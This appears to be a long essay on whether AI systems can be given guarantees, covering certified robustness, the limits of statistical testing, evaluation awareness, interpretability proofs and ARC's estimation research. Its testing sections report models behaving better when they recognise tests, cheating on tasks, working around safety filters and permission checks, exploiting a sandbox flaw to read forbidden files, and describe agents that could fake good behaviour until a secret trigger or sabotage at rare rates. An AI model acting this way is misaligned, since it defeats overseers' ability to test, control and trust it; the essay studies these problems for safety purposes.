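In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both as accurate as possible and robust to small changes in its input. Each input belongs to class A or B and has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000. Each of these is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for A and −0.03 for B. Together, the weak features indicate the right class more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who shifts each of them by 0.06 can make the weak features of an A look just like those of a B, and a shift that small hardly affects the strong feature.

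Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these to keep its overall error rate at 1%. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like those cases, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of them wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

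In this task, the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on how the classifier is trained or verified. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that this loss isn't inevitable for real pictures. If pictures of different classes always differ by more than 2r in at least one pixel value, then changing each pixel value by at most r leaves a picture closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest picture would then be both accurate and robust. For r = 8/255, the difference must exceed 16/255, and any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54/255.

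This argument has two weaknesses. Building the ideal classifier requires knowing every possible picture in each class, and classifying new photographs by the nearest of 50,000 known pictures works badly. Distances within a sample also prove little about the whole population. Robustness and accuracy provably conflict in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Yet if we drew 50,000 inputs from that task, the closest two from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, and the same test requires a difference of only 0.12.

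Human performance is better evidence of how much robustness the task allows. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million generated pictures in 2024, and it withstood the strongest known attacks at 8/255 on 74% of test pictures. Their scaling law predicts a ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its label no longer fits. If they are right, the task rules out perfect robustness at 8/255 but allows far more robustness than anyone has certified.

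Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun proposed a lower ceiling, also in 2024. Some pictures are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and requiring it to give one answer for a whole neighbourhood adds more near the boundaries between classes. From the distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures, they estimated that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above about 67.5% at 2/255. Their reasoning is sound, but the estimate is probably too low. The classifier that withstood attacks of 8/255 on 74% of pictures also withstands changes of 2/255 on those pictures, unless the attacks missed many changes that would have fooled it. The smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 79.3% at length 0.25 and 65.5% at length 0.5, which suggests about 69% at 0.43, the greatest length a 2/255 change can have.

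### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Networks that suit interval analysis can in principle represent the right function, so any accuracy lost in certified training need not come from a limit on what these networks can represent. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives the function's range over every box of inputs to within that tolerance.

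The choice of network matters because interval bounds can be tighter for one network than for another that computes the same function. The bounds on the output of the earlier two-unit network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), are 0 and 2. For 2 ReLU(x) − x, which computes the same function, they are looser, at −1 and 3.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that one can be found efficiently. In 2022, Zi Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to other kinds of network and noted that the size of the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can construct such networks in general, even when starting from a robust network.

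Matthew Mirman, Baader and Martin Vechev had shown in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This doesn't contradict the approximation theorem, which allows a different network for each specification and tolerance.

Tighter bounds can still overestimate a network's range. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 as y + ReLU(x − y). The output never exceeds 1, but intervals give an upper limit of 2, and the best straight-line bound on the ReLU gives 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network can compute this function in a way that lets a verifier find its exact range on every box of inputs by bounding one unit at a time. A verifier can still find the exact range by splitting into cases, but this takes more computation.

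The Lipschitz restriction is milder. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is not known whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

### When size helps

Verification usually gets harder as networks grow, but robustness may require larger ones. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d numbers each more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant is, under mild conditions, at least roughly

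√(n × d / p)

Fitting n training examples takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of values in each example. That would be about 150 million parameters for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and about 190 billion for ImageNet. Both figures are rough, because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have values, which lowers the requirement. A network of the size the law requires may still not be robust.

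The results of Hu and colleagues are consistent with this. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening their network from 64 million to a billion parameters raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at length 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on CIFAR-10 without extra data, moving from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy while lowering certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3% at the largest length they tested.

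These networks stay practical to certify as they grow because each certificate takes one run of the network. Current language models can't use the method as it stands because they rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input by each other and so has no upper limit on its Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz substitutes for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for input changes as large as those other image networks can handle.

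### Where the accuracy goes

The teacher and student networks of Melis and colleagues give the most direct measure of how much accuracy a network loses when it is made provable. For changes of up to 2/255, the teacher's standard accuracy was 88.7% and the student's was 79.2%. The two have the same design, so making this network provable with intervals lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points. At 8/255 the loss was almost 20 points. The teachers were robust to attacks, but α,β-CROWN couldn't verify them on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds per picture.

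Hardly any of the student's shortfall came from the verifier missing proofs. At 2/255, the student withstood strong attacks on 68.4% of images and α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 65.1%, so better verification of the same network could add at most 3.3 points. At 8/255, it could add less than one point. The larger loss happens during training, which sacrifices useful features to keep the intervals tight.

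Training data accounts for another part of the gap. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data without changing the size of their 256-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network, standard accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy at perturbation length 0.14 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. More data may not close the whole gap, because each doubling adds only about five points of certified accuracy, according to a measurement that Brau and colleagues cite.

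On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy can be divided roughly into three parts. An unrestricted classifier scores about 98% on unmodified pictures, and the task seems to allow about 90% under attack, so the task itself accounts for roughly eight points. Current training reaches 74% under attack, another 16 points lower, and Brau and colleagues report that closing this 16-point gap by scale alone would take about a billion times as much computation. The best certified accuracy is 40%, and the remaining 34 points or so are the difference between resisting every known attack and having a proof. Training explains some of that last part, because the certified networks are smaller and had less data, but it is where better proof methods could gain the most.

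## How much can testing guarantee when proof is out of reach?

Developers who will not give up that much accuracy, or whose model is too large for any verifier, have to rely on testing. Enough random tests can support a guaranteed limit on how often the system fails. But the limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, which gets harder to arrange as models become more capable.

### The rule of three

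Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we run n tests on inputs drawn independently from the source that will supply the real ones. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

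p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

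The rule doesn't require knowing how the system works, and the number of tests needed doesn't depend on the system's size. This is the main advantage of testing over the verifiers in VNN-COMP.

Heavy use makes even rare failures hard to rule out by testing. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one request in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the model receives a billion requests a day, that many tests equals about four minutes of use, and the one-in-a-million rate still allows 1,000 failures a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day would take about three billion tests without a failure.

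Testing also requires judging every answer. An automated judge that misses one failure in ten is a minor problem, because 11% more tests make up for it. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can put a limit on how often that kind occurs. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also leave people with 3,000 false alarms to check after three million tests.

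### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

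Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% at the first stage of debugging to 0.08% at the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for slow systems that are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes little more than a year. A chatbot has some of this advantage, since a company can run millions of short conversations in parallel. An agent that works on a task for a day has much less of it. Three million such tests would take more than 8,000 years of running time, or three months with about 33,000 copies running at once. As models take on longer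 tasks, each test costs more, so the same budget supports a weaker limit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined backup systems and good engineering practice as well as tests, and concluded that even all this evidence together could fall short by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their message still valid, although faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure that judges the outputs. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, and that the 1993 paper had not set a fixed number, contrary to a common reading.

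Such reliability may be unnecessary in some cases. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that one can claim more safety if other safeguards prevent accidents and engineers correct each fault after it first appears. This seems reasonable when a single failure is tolerable. The argument is harder to apply to a language model, because retraining to remove one fault can change behaviour elsewhere. Strictly, the count of clean tests then restarts from zero.

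### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A language model generates text partly at random, so a given prompt might produce a harmful answer only once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used these small probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. They could calculate the probability of a particular harmful output from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the output to occur. They then looked at how the highest probability among the prompts rises as the number of prompts grows.

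Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

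Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against measurements on up to 1,000 times as many prompts, and most forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten. Forecasts this accurate can alert a developer that a model with a clean test record will probably fail in use, but they are weaker than a guarantee because nothing ensures that the trend continues. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, testing it on other prompts would not reveal this.

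In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce rare outputs. The rarest occurred about once in a billion inputs, so ordinary sampling would have needed billions of runs. The best method searched for inputs that made the output likely, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. It beat methods that extrapolated from the network's internal values, and both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. Neither kind provides a proven error bound.

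### Three assumptions under strain

The rule of three assumes that tests are drawn from the same distribution as real use, that they are independent and that no adversary chooses the inputs. The first assumption is reasonable for a flight controller, because its makers know what it will have to do. But a generally capable model also handles tasks its makers did not foresee, including ones that users invent after release. A model with an average failure rate of one in a million could still fail every time on a kind of request that makes up a millionth of all use. To set a limit of one failure in a million separately for each of 10,000 kinds of task, a developer would need 30 billion tests.

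Independent tests are hard to produce at this scale, because people cannot write millions of different tests by hand. If a language model generates three million prompts from 1,000 templates, those prompts may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests, which can only support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Developers can also weaken the evidence by testing many versions of a model and releasing one that passes. If 20 versions all have a failure rate of exactly 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing all n tests, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

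A low average failure rate may offer little protection against an adversary. If an attack succeeds once in a million attempts, an attacker who automates ten million attempts is nearly certain to succeed, and can then share the prompt that worked. More capable models are more valuable targets, and attackers can use them to search for weaknesses in other models.

Guarantees from testing also depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use, an assumption engineers rarely need to state for ordinary software.

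### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked models to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families studied, the newest model scored highest.

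These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly, and a model at work may not consider whether it is being tested. The scores may also partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the transcripts, since the tests were mostly short questions and the real transcripts included more coding sessions. Li and colleagues found that every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and this kind of difference can change how models rank.

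Models' unprompted behavior is more relevant. According to Li and colleagues, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often. Counting such remarks can miss awareness that a model doesn't express. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, internal signals suggested unexpressed awareness in 6.5% of conversation turns, while the model mentioned it in only 1.1%.

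The figure is higher for newer models, though it was measured differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded from internal signals that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

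One experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

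Tests can still be useful when a model recognises some of them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 90% of tests that it recognises and behaves in the rest exactly as it would in real use. Only a tenth of the tests then count, so the limit becomes 30/n, and a developer can make up for this by running ten times as many tests. Running more tests will not help if the model recognises every test of a particular kind, such as those that give it a chance to disable its monitoring.

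Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last reply from a recorded conversation and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that the conversation still contained traces of the model that wrote the original, even when they replaced up to nine messages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

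Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a billion completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases a day. Monitoring also counts only the cases it catches, usually after the model has acted.

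### An agent that plans to pass

In *Science* in 2024, Michael K. Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues argued that some long-term planning agents cannot be tested safely at all. These agents choose plans according to how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent may find that the best plan involves escaping human control, because people could otherwise stop it from reaching its goal.

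A test could give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but a dangerous agent might take it, and the test itself would cause the disaster. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable dangerous agent might notice and behave well, since passing the test gets it released. A safe agent would also pass, so the result would not distinguish the two. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability.

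This argument is strong for the agents they describe. A clean record is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed, and more tests of the same kind do not help. It is less clear that the argument applies to present models. Fable 5.2's response to one line of text shows that being told about a test can change its behaviour, but does not show that it has a long-term plan. It is also hard to build tests that give a model no real opportunity to misbehave. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

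An agent that planned to misbehave once deployed would not need to distinguish every test from real use. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and wait for something that no tester could fake, such as a message signed with a secret key. Even the best model that Li and colleagues measured often confuses tests with real use, but a low average score does not rule out complete certainty in a few cases.

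An agent could also pass without recognising tests, by misbehaving at random in one case out of ten million. It would have a 74% chance of passing three million tests, and at a billion uses a day it would misbehave about 100 times a day. The bound from the rule of three would still hold, since this rate is below one in a million. But 100 deliberate acts of sabotage could do far more harm than 100 ordinary mistakes. Anthropic now tests whether its models can intentionally take an action at a very low rate.

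### Testing the trilemma

Agarwal argues that the limits of testing also limit verification. Under Agarwal's trilemma, no verifier for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The proof of its statistical half starts from the fact that a fast verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same answers on all of them. The verifier must then reach the same verdict on both. A sound verifier rejects the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore not complete.

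Two systems that give the same answers need not get the same verdict if the verifier can read their parameters. In Agarwal's toy example, such a verifier only has to compare the threshold with the limit of 0.05.

Even a verifier that only runs tests does well here if it chooses the right one. On the input 0.05, the toy system outputs 1 exactly when its threshold is below 0.05. If the verifier approves the systems that output 1 and rejects the rest, its only mistake is to reject a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a much larger loss, in which a verifier with n queries wrongly rejects every aligned system in an interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 5% of all thresholds for nine queries. But after the verifier has chosen its queries, this proof moves the limit from 0.05 to the middle of the widest gap between them. The result therefore applies to a verifier that has to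 choose its tests without knowing the specification.

Agarwal also claims that the statistical half would still hold if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems. This is wrong for the verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied. With such a method, a verifier could read a ReLU network's parameters and quickly decide whether any input in a bounded region breaks a simple specification. The verifier would be sound, complete and tractable for that problem.

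Agarwal's experiment supports the same conclusion. The specification required a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval analysis proved this for 49% of the square, a region containing infinitely many inputs, without testing them one by one. It failed on boxes covering 64% or more of the square, which Agarwal presents as confirmation of the theorem. A simpler explanation is that the intervals became too loose. Thirty-two units can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact method could check the whole square almost instantly. The specification might also be false on part of the square, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

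The argument does apply to people who can only query a model, including most outside evaluators of commercial models. Reading the parameters of a model of that size would help them only as far as anyone can understand its internals. Agarwal rightly advises them to state which inputs a safety claim covers, what error probability it allows and what it leaves out. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, so the figure doesn't guarantee anything about how GPT-4 responds to other prompts.

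## Can understanding a network's internals yield proofs about it?

Reading a network's parameters helps a verifier most when somebody knows what those parameters do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network carries out. Someone who knows the algorithm may be able to prove that it works without checking every case, as a programmer can with a sorting routine. Researchers have done this for very small transformers, but the small parts they could not explain badly weakened the proofs. One research group has responded by replacing proofs with estimates.

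### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove a lower limit on the accuracy of each of 151 small transformers over all possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 lists, or about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. For lists of ten numbers, the same proof would need about 10^18 runs.

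To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, which is about 3.4 times larger for each increase of one in the number. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights and outputs the one with the highest score. In the list 50, 45, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 480 times as much weight as the 45. The list 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder, because the 50 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

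One proof uses only part of this account. It shows that the network must answer correctly for a list if it answers correctly for certain simpler lists, each with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. With some reuse of intermediate results, the proof takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than checking every list. It proves an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

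The shortest proofs use the whole account and need about 2^21 operations, but the best of them proves an accuracy of only 70%. Even reaching 70% required care in minimising sums. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately is fast, but the result can be far too low because each term can use a different y. If we know that g hardly depends on z, we can add its average over z to f and minimise the small remainder separately. Without this step, the proved accuracy fell from 70% to 35%.

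Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter when the explanation used in the proof matched the network more closely.

These proofs need no special training, so verifying a network doesn't reduce its accuracy. But 60 random tests without an error would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a network is at least 95% accurate, and these networks would usually pass them. The proof removes the remaining doubt about that claim, but 95% accuracy is far too low a guarantee to rule out rare failures.

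### Small errors that add up

The attention weights come from a table of scores, the product of several grids of numbers. The strongest pattern in the table is a simple one, that larger numbers get higher scores. It is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern, so replacing the table with it changes little.

Computing the full table takes time, so Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each grid before multiplying them. The error in each grid was small, but they had no account of how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

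Adding up 100 errors, each +1 or −1, shows why. If the errors are independent and both signs are equally likely, the total will usually be within 20 of zero, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total as far from zero as 100. In a deep network, this worst-case limit can grow with each layer, as it does in bound propagation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, understanding a large model's main algorithm would not be enough to prove much about the model.

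Their networks also had no ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tackles a ReLU layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes how one such network works on a clock with 113 hours. It represents the inputs a and b as waves of five frequencies, combines them using the trigonometric rules for sums of angles, and gives each possible answer c the score

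Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the five frequencies k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several to separate them clearly.

Earlier work described this algorithm but did not explain how the ReLU layer carries out its part. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the layer as a numerical approximation of an integral and supports this with a formal proof. Anyone could check such a network by trying all 12,769 possible sums, so the result matters as a method for larger problems.

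Compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this because an accurate, simple explanation should give a tight bound with little computation.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones might solve the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is pursuing this idea through heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure, treating parts as independent unless they have a known connection. For the 100 errors, it would predict a total error of about ten.

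The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

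But if the conditions share a cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC answers that any such connection has an explanation, and that a good estimator would take that explanation into account.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimator exists for every type of network. It would receive the network's parameters and an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the length of the parameters. It would have to estimate the network's average output in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times, with a mean squared error no larger than that of N random samples. ARC requires this accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation written for one known question could contain the answer.

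The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, we initially estimate its average output as 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without further explanation of the network's behaviour, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because it would still count every untested input as 0. This estimate could be very wrong, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could not distort it in the way it would distort an estimate from sampling.

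ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as long and obscure as the network itself. It hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe and then train the model to reduce that probability. Somebody would still have to specify what counts as a catastrophe.

### Better than sampling on random networks

The strongest results so far concern networks with random parameters. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate averages, variances and more complex correlations layer by layer. For example, if x follows a standard bell curve in the earlier two-unit network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The network's average is therefore about 0.80, which we can work out without running it. In larger networks, the values inside don't follow a bell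 curve exactly, so the method uses the more complex correlations to correct for this.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, their method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. Given the same computation, the best versions of the method had about 1/1,000 of sampling's squared error on networks with two hidden layers, and 1/10 to 1/100 on networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened a contest to improve the estimates for networks of that depth, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

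The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

None of this yet gives a guarantee for a trained model. The proved error is an average over random parameters, and training selects parameters that are far from random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator as an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that an explanation of limited length has to cover a model's hidden scheming, even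 when the scheming contributes nothing to its performance in training, while leaving out countless other details that are irrelevant to that performance.

ARC had also hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. The squared error of sampling with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version of the conjecture, and that they verified the counterexample in Lean. The original conjecture is therefore very likely false.

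Hilton and colleagues consider this only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires the estimator only to match sampling. But they had hoped to use the finite sum as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic", which still has no exact definition, and without one nobody can prove or disprove the principle.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach assumes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that give every input a different output.

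Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

1. For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π makes V accept.

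A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have property P by coincidence. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be about 10^−445. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

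If V had to reject every circuit without property P, π would be a proof that the circuit has P, and the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP. Every true specification of the kind Katz and colleagues studied for ReLU networks would then have a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, some networks meet their specifications even though no short proof of this exists.

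The conjecture requires less, because V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The chance that it has P is about 37%. V must accept the circuits that have P, and would probably also accept many of the other 63%, since nothing obvious distinguishes them. V is therefore not sound, and its acceptance would be evidence that a circuit has P rather than a guarantee.

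Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for random neural networks, in which the surprising property is that no input from a given set produces an all-negative output. This property is a coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in wide, deep networks, near-independence requires units whose output averages zero when their input follows a standard normal distribution. ReLU units average 0.40, and a random ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more similar as the network gets deeper. Subtracting 0.40 from each unit's output solves this problem.

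If the conjecture is true, at least this kind of striking regularity always has a short explanation that a computer can check. That would be encouraging, since it would suggest that regularities in models need not become inexplicable as the models grow. But it would not provide a way to find the explanations. ARC hopes to find them during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the total computation without making the model less capable.

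If the conjecture is false, no efficient verifier can recognise every circuit with the property while rejecting almost all random ones. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that inscrutable circuits could then be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. Their conclusion is stronger than a refutation would justify, because a few exceptional circuits of each size could refute the conjecture, and training might never produce anything like them. The Alignment Research Center would still take a refutation seriously and might change its research direction. It expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance.

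### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient test finds it, even with full access to the parameters. As with the planted trap in *The Alignment Trap*, it is unclear whether ordinary training produces anything like this. The Alignment Research Center proposes to avoid the problem by watching the training process, but this would not help someone who receives a finished model from a developer they don't trust.

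A defender may sometimes be able to remove a model's hidden behaviour without finding it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can be done for certain mathematically simple tasks if the defender uses the suspect model to build a new one that keeps its useful behaviour. Those tasks are much simpler than the ones language models perform.

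## Do more capable AI systems make guarantees cheaper?

Nobody knows how to prove much about a large trained model, but AI systems have become very good at proving things about ordinary software. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs about widely used programs, on a far larger scale than human experts had ever managed. These proofs are the best evidence against a general tradeoff between capability and guarantees, because more capable AI made them practical.

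### Why nobody has to trust the prover

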